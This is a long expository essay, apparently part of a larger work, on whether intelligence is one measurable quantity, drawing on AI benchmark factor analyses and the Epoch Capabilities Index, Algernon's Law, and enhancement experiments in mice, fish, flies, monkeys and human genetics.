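### The general factor in AI systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. The best-known study of whether a single factor underlies benchmark results is by Ilić and Gignac, who examined 591 language models. They found one factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but he had only 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

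The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance. The figure may be lower because the benchmarks were more varied than most, with tasks such as operating a computer and answering questions about videos.

These results appear to support the single-quantity claim more strongly for AI systems than for people, partly because developers release better models every few months. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The same would happen in a study of people aged from 4 to 40, because adults would beat small children at both jigsaws and spelling even if the two skills were unrelated.

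Krakauer tested how much this matters by subtracting each benchmark's average improvement over time. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. He also found signs that the general factor is weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer says he cannot confirm the change statistically.

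Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns analysed scores on 19 sets of reasoning problems and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the factors jointly explained. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network, accounted for almost half of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the supposed general ability mostly reflected size. He then built a statistical model of the scores that adjusted for size and for the way scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. The dominant factor split into two of similar importance, accounting for 41% and 36%, and a third accounting for 14%.

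Kearns's own results weaken this apparent support for his explanation. A version that allowed for the flattening but ignored size gave almost the same split, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the treatment of the scores probably broke up the general factor. In a way, that is a bigger problem for the single-quantity claim, because whether a study finds one dominant factor can depend on a technical choice by the researcher. The correlations are more robust than the factors. Among Kearns's 19 problem sets, the average correlation was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he controlled for size.

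### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark nearly as well as on a similar one. Epoch gives this as its main reason for having an index that assigns each model a single number.

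Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Their formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

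In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 σ(−0.8), or 31%, and GPT-5 σ(1.3), or 79%. In practice, the researchers work backwards from real scores, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through their links to other models and benchmarks.

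The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method on data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored 125.8 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise of about 41 points is roughly twice the gap between the two reference models.

It is harder to say what 41 points amount to. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the ECI is not tied to any measure with a meaning outside the index, which is a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, when the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that rate had held throughout, 41 points would be about eight doublings.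 But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on such a scale come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

A single number also cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of programming problems and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Two models with the same index can therefore be good at different things, like A and B in the invented example. A highly specialised model can get a low index despite being excellent in its own field. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that the index uses each model's best result on each benchmark across settings, such as different amounts of thinking.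 The settings that suit one test may not suit another, so the index may combine results that no single setup would produce.

### A single number for a procedure

The ECI only covers AI models. Legg and Hutter's measure is far more ambitious, since it gives a number to any agent at all, including a squirrel. It turns their definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Σ adds up the results over every environment a computer could simulate. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit of complexity,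 so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze that takes 3 bits to describe and a card game that takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.4 in the card game has a weighted sum of 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. Another agent earns 0.6 and 1.0, for a sum of about 0.106, so the first agent is slightly more intelligent by this measure.

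But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the card game took 3 bits and the maze took 5, the first agent would get 0.075 and the second about 0.144, reversing their order. Choosing a programming language therefore raises the same problem as choosing between Model X and Model Y. Weighting all environments equally would not avoid the problem, because by the no-free-lunch theorem every agent would then do equally well on average. Also, no procedure can work out K for every environment, so researchers cannot calculate Υ exactly and have to estimate it from samples.

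Despite these problems, the measure shows that someone can regard intelligence as an algorithm rather than a substance and still put every mind on one scale. In the formula, π is a complete procedure that determines what the agent does next after any possible history of observations and rewards. Υ is a single quantity that measures how well the whole procedure works, and nothing in the formula represents an amount of something inside the agent. The only way to raise Υ is to replace π with a different procedure.

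### Large gaps and small ones

A ranking is most reliable where the gap between scores is large. Epoch AI publishes its ECI values with 90% intervals. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain. The smaller o1-mini scored 136.6 and o3 scored 147.1, and their intervals are more than 7 points apart.

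The order of the models also seems to hold when the tests change. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar one-number model to a different collection of tasks, in which AI systems act over many steps, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch's. A useful scale needs this kind of agreement, at least among language models.

Comparisons between AI systems and people are less secure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call a strange intelligence, superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. There may be no exact date when such a system reaches human level, because the date would depend on how much weight each task is given. So the starting point in the definition of a fast takeoff, "about human level", is vague. The end point can still be clear, since a system that beat people at practically every task would rank above them under almost any weighting.

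Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a linear scale to plot it on. Forecasting that AI will be far more capable than people requires only a ranking with large gaps, but forecasting that its intelligence will double every few months requires a scale on which doubling means something. The ECI is not such a scale because its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 200 would not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100.

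### Whether there is one thing to add

Even a perfect correlation between abilities would not show that they share a cause that someone could increase. Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that are good at many things. A general factor would appear in both worlds, but only the deep world contains anything like a single ingredient.

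There is some evidence for both the deep world and the contingent world. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, as one would expect in the deep world. Evidence for the contingent world comes from the second-largest component in Epoch's data, after general capability. Models score high on this component if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" and connects it with Anthropic's focus on programming, which apparently did not make the models exceptional at mathematics as well. The component is only borderline statistically significant, so Epoch treats it as weak evidence. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data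 may be better evidence, though that data might also improve performance on other tasks.

Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual skill and checking whether their scores correlate with the general factor. If they do, the contingent explanation becomes less likely, since no developer would have paid to train that skill separately. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for it.

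## Whether a small biological change can make an animal much smarter

Correlations between test scores don't show whether increasing one thing could make a mind better at many tasks. Animal experiments test this more directly, because researchers can make one change and see which abilities improve. They have added single genes to mice, bred fish for larger brains and transplanted human brain cells into newborn mice. Several of these changes made the animals learn faster or remember for longer. But most of the gains were on a few simple tests, and none made an animal much smarter in general. An argument from evolution predicts roughly this result, though the argument has important exceptions.

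### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, put the argument as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

- Greater intelligence would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.
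- If a simple change could greatly raise intelligence, some ancestor would have had it already, through a chance mutation.
- A mutation that helped its carriers reproduce, once all its effects are counted, would have spread to nearly everyone.

People today do not have a simple mutation that makes them much more intelligent. So if one is possible, it must also do some harm, and in ancestral conditions that harm must have outweighed the benefit.

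The premise about mutation is the weakest, because some changes that are simple for a surgeon cannot arise by mutation. Surgeons routinely implant electrodes, for example, but no mutation will make a child grow one. The argument therefore covers only changes that a small alteration to the genome could produce, a much narrower class than physically small changes.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a change that leaves a person with fewer descendants may not be bad for that person. Yudkowsky made this point himself, and most of his essay is about ways around the law. He imagined stimulating one part of a child's brain for years so that it took over neurons from its neighbours. The child would become a specialist, brilliant at one kind of thinking and worse at others. He had no experimental evidence that this would work, and he admitted that nobody could predict the side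 effects.

Yudkowsky was a teenager at the time, and later attributed the phrase to his wild and reckless youth. He said he would rather call it a principle or cite Nick Bostrom's version, but he kept the underlying worry. In January 2009 he wrote that improving on the human brain is "not that simple", even if enlarging the frontal cortex looked like the obvious next step after the evolution of humans from apes. Every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts, so a larger frontal cortex would send stronger signals to regions adapted to weaker ones. One improvement might work, and perhaps a second, but each would take the brain further from the conditions in which its parts had worked together, so a fifth or sixth would be more likely to break something.

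This is the algorithm view applied to brains. It is plausible but can be overstated, because organisms tolerate a good deal of interference. Surgeons can transplant kidneys even though kidneys did not evolve to be transplanted, and many people recover abilities after a stroke because other parts of the brain take over. Only experiments can settle how much change a brain can absorb.

Yudkowsky has also come to think that enhancement is worth attempting. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he suggests amplifying human intelligence as a main way, or even the main way, to avoid extinction from AI, provided people can delay the most dangerous systems for a while. He could hold this view without believing that enhancement is easy.

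### Why new machinery needs many parts at once

A calculation shows why a single mutation is unlikely to give anyone a new mental faculty. Suppose a new piece of brain machinery needs ten parts, each of which depends on a different gene, and does nothing unless all ten are present. If half the population has each part and the parts occur independently, the chance that a given person has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

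That person's children would probably not have the machinery either, because sexual reproduction would break up the set of genes. In a simplified model, a child gets each part's gene at random from one parent or the other. If one parent has all ten parts and the other is an average member of the population, the child has a 3/4 chance of getting any given part and a (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of getting all ten.

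Assuming that half the population has each part is also very generous, since a new mutation starts in one individual. If only 1% of people had each part, the chance of a person having all ten would be 1 in 10²⁰, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

Complex machinery therefore has to evolve more or less one part at a time, with each new part useful in combination with parts that nearly everyone already has. This explains why healthy people have the same brain regions and the same types of neuron, and differ mostly in finer adjustments. For the same reason, a single mutation can change a setting on an existing machine, such as how long a receptor stays open or how many times a cell divides before it becomes a neuron, but it cannot supply a new machine with ten parts. If one of those settings was holding back the rest of the brain, changing it could make a large difference.

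The same calculation implies that engineers have an advantage over mutation. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that a genetic engineer could work out the full set of changes in advance and make them all at once. Ten edits to a genome would still be a tiny physical change, but not a simple one, because someone would first have to know which ten to make.

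### Three kinds of exception

Bostrom and colleagues turned the evolutionary argument into a test for proposed human enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. For each proposal, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A proposal passes if there is a good answer, and they describe three kinds.

The trade-offs of having a larger brain have changed. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal. A larger head also made birth more dangerous, because it had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits, so slightly more brain growth before birth might now be beneficial. The benefit might be modest, though. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between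 brain size and cognitive ability in people, which means that differences in size are associated with only about 16% of the variation in ability.

They are more cautious about stimulants that let people sleep less, because saving energy is only one function of sleep and scientists do not understand the others well. Until it is known what a person would lose by sleeping less, nobody can say whether modern life has made that trade-off more favorable.

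Another answer is that people want things that never helped anyone leave more descendants. Contraceptives are the clearest example. Humans never evolved an off-switch for fertility, since it would have left them with fewer descendants, but that is no objection to the pill. Likewise, someone might welcome a great talent for mathematics even if it came with a poorer sense of smell or a wish for fewer children.

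Finally, evolution could not have produced some improvements. No animal can grow a silicon chip. In other cases, every small step towards an improvement leaves the animal worse off. The appendix may be an example, since people might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. Some helpful mutations may also not have had enough time to spread. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to 50%. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, and our species is only about 300,000 years old.

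The challenge is most useful before an experiment, when it can prompt researchers to look for drawbacks they might otherwise miss. Afterwards, almost any result can be made to fit it. If a change makes an animal smarter with no visible drawback, a defender of Algernon's Law can say that the drawback is hidden, and a critic can say that the trade-offs have changed. Laboratory experiments are especially open to this dispute because a caged animal has unlimited food and no predators. A mouse that needed 10% more food to fuel its brain would starve sooner in a bad winter but do well in a laboratory.

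### Mice with an extra receptor gene

The most famous attempt is the 1999 mouse experiment by Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues, which The Christian Science Monitor reported. *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) reviews it together with a follow-up from the same laboratory. The researchers focused on the NMDA receptor, a channel on the surface of neurons that opens only if a neighbouring neuron releases the chemical glutamate while the receiving neuron is already active. The receptor therefore detects when two neurons are active together, and the connection between them becomes stronger.

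Versions of the receptor that contain a component called NR2B stay open longer, and young animals have more of them than adults do. The team suspected this was one reason adults learn less easily. They injected an extra copy of the NR2B gene into fertilised mouse eggs, with a control sequence that switched it on in the forebrain after birth. The altered mice had about twice the usual amount of NR2B in the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They grew and mated normally. The researchers called them Doogie mice, after a television character who becomes a doctor as a teenager.

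In one test, each mouse spent five minutes with two objects. Later the researchers replaced one of the objects and measured how long the mouse explored the new one, since mice that remember the old objects prefer the new one. After an hour, the 27 altered mice and 14 ordinary mice did equally well. After one day and after three days, the altered mice showed a much stronger preference for the new object, but after a week the advantage was gone. The altered mice's memory lasted several times as long, which is a large gain on one test.

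In a pool of cloudy water, 13 mice with an extra gene learned to find a hidden platform faster than 15 ordinary mice. The difference was clear by the third training session, but the ordinary mice had caught up by the sixth. The extra gene sped up this kind of learning but did not raise the level the mice eventually reached.

The altered mice also froze more when they returned to a cage where they had received a shock, or heard a tone that had come with one. A more timid mouse would do the same, so the extra freezing alone is not clear evidence of intelligence. But when the shocks stopped, the altered mice stopped freezing sooner than the others. That is hard to explain by timidity and fits the idea that they were faster to learn both to expect a shock and to stop expecting it.

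The follow-up experiment in 2001 makes the result look less like an upgrade. For three hours a day over two weeks, Tang's team put half of the ordinary mice and half of the altered ones in a large box with toys, tunnels, a wheel and pictures on the walls. The team changed the contents every two days. According to Flinn, the four groups ranked as follows.

| Test | Ordinary mice | Ordinary mice with toys | Altered mice | Altered mice with toys |
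|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear learning | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Recognising new objects | Lowest | Middle | Middle | Highest |

Two weeks with toys helped ordinary mice as much as the extra gene did. On the fear tests, the toys helped ordinary mice but gave the altered mice no further improvement. On the object test, the gene and the toys each helped with or without the other. The two seem to have worked partly through the same receptor, since NR2B in ordinary mice rose by 250% after their time with the toys.

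Flinn points out that most laboratory animals live in bare cages, so researchers may be studying impoverished brains. If so, the gene may have partly made up for deprivation the cages caused. Robin Hanson was sceptical about broad improvements except when they came from removing an artificial restriction, and life in an empty cage might well count as one. The gain in the best group on the object test suggests that deprivation is not the full explanation, but nobody can tell from these experiments how much the gene would do for a wild mouse.

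### Whether the mouse result holds up

Other experiments have found similar gains. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* describes a test of a different kind of memory, in which mice had to remember which arm of a T-shaped maze they had visited and choose the other one. After a one-minute delay, altered mice were right 75.1% of the time and ordinary mice 55.2%. After three minutes, the figures were 63.5% and 50%. A mouse that guesses gets 50%, so the ordinary mice had forgotten completely by then, while the altered mice still remembered something.

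Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation*, added NR2B to rats, and the rats' memory also improved. This is some evidence for the portability claim, since the same addition worked in another species. But rats and mice are close relatives, and their neurons use the receptor in much the same way. It would be more surprising if NR2B also helped an octopus, because the ancestors of octopuses and mice diverged more than 500 million years ago.

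*Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* lists several single changes besides the one to NR2B that have also improved memory in mice, including extra copies of two genes, CaMKIV and Adcy1, and a molecule that blocks the enzyme calcineurin. Most of them act on the same chain of chemical signals, through which activity at a connection between neurons switches on genes that strengthen that connection, so they look like ways of adjusting one process rather than separate ways of increasing intelligence.

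However, an attempt at Oxford to repeat the original experiment largely failed. Hoon (2011), in *The Effect of Manipulating the Expression of the NR2B Subunit*, tested two groups of mice. In the first, altered males tended to learn the water maze faster than ordinary males, as in 1999, but altered females were slower than ordinary females. Tang's team had used only males. Altered and ordinary mice did not differ on the object test. In the second group, the altered mice did no better than ordinary mice in the water maze. Hoon confirmed that these mice had the extra gene and more NR2B in the hippocampus, so the gene was still active. She could not explain the discrepancy but suggested that the animals' living conditions might have differed.

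That would fit the results with the toys. If the Oxford mice lived in more interesting cages, the ordinary ones may already have had most of the benefit the gene could give. Chance is another possible explanation, since larger experiments often fail to confirm results from a dozen or so animals per group. The results probably mean that extra NR2B can improve memory in mice, but that whether it helps, and how much, depends on the animal's sex, its upbringing and the test.

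In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) reported a drawback of the gene. Altered mice reacted like ordinary ones to brief pain but more strongly to the lasting pain of inflammation. When researchers injected an irritant under the skin, the altered mice licked the spot more. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* shows the same effect in a second line of altered mice, so the effect is less likely to result from where the gene happened to land in the genome. The gene may affect both memory and pain because the brain strengthens connections in much the same way when it stores a memory and when pain persists. In *Better Mouse Memory Comes at a Price*, Stull reported the suggestion that memory and lasting pain might share a pathway in other vertebrates too, including humans.

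Algernon's Law predicts side effects like this one, but they do not confirm it. The law is about reproduction, and these experiments did not measure whether altered mice would leave fewer descendants in the wild. Extra sensitivity to an inflamed paw might even help a wild mouse if it stopped the mouse from walking on that paw.

### Fish and flies

Breeding is slower than adding a gene, but it can alter many genes at once, even if no one knows what those genes do. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers started with 75 pairs in each of three replicates. They let each pair breed, then killed the parents because they could not weigh the brain of a live fish. The offspring of the 30 pairs with the largest brains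 for their body length became the next generation of the large-brained line, and the offspring of the 30 pairs with the smallest became the next generation of the small-brained line.

*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that lines bred for large and small brains differed in relative brain size by 9% after only two generations, and traces the difference to the activity of a single gene. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons. Evidently, selective breeding can change brain size quickly without any new biological mechanism.

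The large-brained females also did better in a learning task in which they had to tell different numbers of symbols apart to find food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males were faster at learning their way through a maze to reach a female. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the females' result showed that larger brains are better at learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

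A later experiment gives the doubters some support. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, so the fish had to unlearn what they had just learned. Brain size did not predict how they approached the task. A larger brain may help a guppy with some kinds of learning but not others.

All these experiments compare large-brained fish with small-brained fish rather than with ordinary ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from the small-brained fish being worse than ordinary guppies, and the large-brained fish could be much less of an improvement than the comparison suggests. In the original experiment, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer young in their first brood, which is roughly the trade-off one would expect if brains and guts compete for energy. But larger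 brains also went with more developed sexual traits in males, which may help them attract mates.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They gave the flies two flavours of food, one of which they had made bitter, then removed the bitterness and let the flies choose where to lay eggs. Flies that still avoided the flavour that had been bitter became the parents of the next generation. Within about 15 generations, the flies were clearly better at learning this kind of association. In 2003 they reported that larvae from the better-learning lines did worse than others when competing for scarce food. The larvae had no use for the ability at the time, so the disadvantage seems to come from having it rather than from using it.

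The fly result is the best support for Algernon's Law among these experiments, because the researchers selected directly for learning and then measured something close to survival. It also shows how much the disadvantage of better learning depends on conditions. When food is plentiful, larvae have less need to compete, and the better learners might have almost no disadvantage.

### Human cells and genes in other animals

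In 2013, Xiaoning Han and colleagues tried something much closer to adding a substance when they injected human glial progenitor cells into the brains of newborn mice. Glia are non-neuronal brain cells that, among other things, supply neurons with energy and regulate the connections between them. The injected cells spread through the forebrain, and many became human astrocytes, which are larger and more complex than a mouse's own. As adults, these mice learned faster than ordinary mice on tests of fear learning, maze navigation and memory for object locations. Mice given glia from other mice did not improve, so the benefit seems to have come from something particular to the human cells.

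Human glia worked in the brains of mice, which is a striking case for portability. They worked because mice and humans inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, and human glia can still respond to signals from mouse neurons. The addition was also more complex than the word "injection" suggests, because each cell contains a whole human genome and the machinery to use it. The researchers were transplanting the product of a long evolution, which they did not need to understand.

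In 2019 Lei Shi and colleagues reported producing 11 macaque monkeys with copies of the human version of MCPH1, a gene involved in brain development. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly than usual, as human brains do, but did not grow larger. In a test where they had to pick out a picture they had seen shortly before, the monkeys remembered better and reacted faster than ordinary macaques. Only a few monkeys took the test, so the result is weak evidence for a general gain in intelligence, or even for a reliable gain in memory.

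Researchers have since tried smaller pieces of human-specific DNA. In 2025, Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a nearby gene is, and the mice's brains grew about 6.5% larger. The same year, Robert Darnell's laboratory at Rockefeller University changed a single building block in the mouse protein NOVA1 to match the human version, and the mice made different calls. These tiny changes affected the brain or behaviour, but neither result shows that the mice became smarter.

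### How much smarter the animals became

The size of these gains depends on how one measures them. In the T-shaped maze, the altered mice scored about 20 percentage points higher than ordinary mice after a one-minute delay. Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, the altered mice scored 25 points higher and the ordinary mice 5 points higher, which sounds like a fivefold improvement. Neither figure measures how much more intelligent the altered mice were. On Legg and Hutter's definition, that depends on performance in a wide range of environments, and the tests covered only a few.

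Most of the tests measured how quickly an animal formed a memory or how long it kept one. Better memory is useful for many things and could plausibly be a general improvement, but the guppies that learned some tasks faster showed no difference in strategy on another, and the altered mice's advantage in the water maze disappeared with practice. None of the experiments showed an animal solving a kind of problem that its ordinary relatives could not solve at all. A small biological change can therefore improve particular abilities, at least in some conditions, but there is little evidence that it can make an animal much smarter.

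Several of these changes together might do more. The experiments mostly changed one thing at a time, so they cannot show whether the gains would add up or whether, as Yudkowsky feared, each further change would be more likely to upset the rest. The nearest thing to evidence about combinations comes from human genetics.

### Many small genetic effects in people

Some single mutations greatly reduce human intelligence. Defects in MCPH1, for example, cause microcephaly, in which the brain is much smaller than normal. Geneticists have not found any common variant that raises intelligence by a comparable amount. This asymmetry is expected in a system that is already well adjusted, because many more changes would harm it than improve it.

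Ordinary differences in intelligence between people come from a very large number of genetic variants that each have a very small effect. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA and test scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with the scores. But their predictions from DNA accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores in other groups of people. The remaining genetic influence is spread over variants that are too rare, or have too small an effect, for a study of that size to measure well.

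Many small effects can add up, so this does not necessarily rule out a small change that makes someone much smarter. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ, that each has a better and a worse version that are equally common, and that all the effects are equal and add together. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person has 10,000 better copies out of a possible 20,000. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people are spread around that average, is about 71 copies. If genetic differences give IQ a standard deviation of 10 points, each better copy adds about 0.14 points.

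Replacing 100 worse copies with better ones would then raise a person's IQ by about 14 points, nearly enough to move an average person into the top sixth of the population. The physical change would be tiny, since it would alter only 100 places in a genome of about three billion letters. But it would not be simple, because a geneticist would need to know which 100 places to alter, and a variant that predicts high scores is often only located near the one that causes them.

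The same model makes the absurd prediction that replacing all 10,000 worse copies would add about 1,400 IQ points. Nobody knows what an IQ that high would mean. The assumption that effects simply add may be roughly right within the normal range, where nobody has more than a few hundred better copies above the average. But that gives little reason to think it would hold for a person with thousands more, whose brain would be unlike any that has existed.

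Animal breeding suggests that the limit may lie well beyond the normal range. Modern meat chickens grow to about four times the weight of those from the 1950s at the same age, mostly because breeders kept selecting genetic variants that each had a small effect. They also have more leg and heart problems. Weight is a simpler trait than intelligence, so the comparison shows only that many small genetic changes can take an animal far outside its old range, and that this can harm its health.

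Selecting among embryos would be less drastic than editing. If a couple picked the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten, the expected gain over a random choice would be about 11 points, given a perfect genetic predictor and the same assumptions as before. With a predictor that captures 5% of the variation, the gain would be at most about 3.6 points. Repeating the process could add more, but each round would normally take a human generation. Supporters of much larger gains, such as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, therefore look to advances in reproductive biology and to brain-computer interfaces, and call for money and researchers to develop them.

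Algernon's Law is a weaker argument against many small changes than against one large one. A variant that adds 0.14 IQ points would have affected reproduction so little that natural selection could take hundreds of thousands of years to spread it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which evolution hasn't had enough time. However, some of the variants that lower intelligence may have stayed common because they do something useful elsewhere in the body. Geneticists can look for this by checking whether people with many of the intelligence-raising variants have more of certain diseases, or fewer children. Until they know the answer for the particular variants involved, they can't say whether a hundred edits would raise intelligence with little harm or bring a hundred small side effects like the mouse's inflamed paw.

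## What the difference between apes and humans shows

None of the altered mice, fish or monkeys became much smarter in general, but one line of apes did. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in animal evolution. Humans have since spread over the whole planet and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees live in a few African forests.

Both sides of the dispute over fast AI takeoff cite the difference between apes and humans. Proponents argue that a modest change to an ape brain produced an enormous gap in ability, so a modest change to an AI system might do the same. Critics answer that most of the gap opened long after the brain had stopped growing, as people accumulated knowledge, and that AI systems trained on human writing already benefit from that knowledge. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what changed in the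 brain and how much of the gap that change explains.

### Brain volume

Brains rarely fossilise, but a cast of the inside of a skull gives a good estimate of the volume of the brain it held. Such casts are a much poorer guide to how the brain was organised, according to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, collected the average volumes for human relatives and ancestors, including these:

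| Species | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo floresiensis*, about 100,000 years ago | 426 | 1 |

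Living chimpanzees average 405 ml, so a human brain is about 3.3 times as large.

Brain growth was irregular. Some small-brained species began making stone tools more than 2.8 million years ago, something no wild ape does today, and their brains did not grow noticeably as a result. Later, brains grew separately in at least three branches of the genus *Homo*. Part of the early growth accompanied larger bodies, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* explains. In our own species, average brain size has fallen by about 11% since the Ice Age.

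### Neuron counts

The number of cells in a brain cannot be determined from its volume. *All brains are made of this* describes the isotropic fractionator, a method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues use to count them. They break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei intact, producing an even suspension. They then count the nuclei in small samples, use a stain to identify those from neurons, and scale the counts up to the full volume.

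In 2009 the group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares this with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from the brains of four men, which had about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion neurons. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and counted only 62 to 72 billion. Nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference. The stain used to identify neurons also misses some types.

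Even so, humans clearly have far more neurons than chimpanzees. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, the ratio is between about 2.2 and 3.5.

### More of the same tissue

The simplest explanation of human intelligence is that people have more of what other primates have. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that it divides them between the cortex and the rest of the brain as other primate brains do. On this view, summarised in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, human abilities might simply reflect the total number of neurons.

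This explanation is the closest to the substance view. It predicts that species with more neurons will be more capable and suggests that another tripling might bring another large gain.

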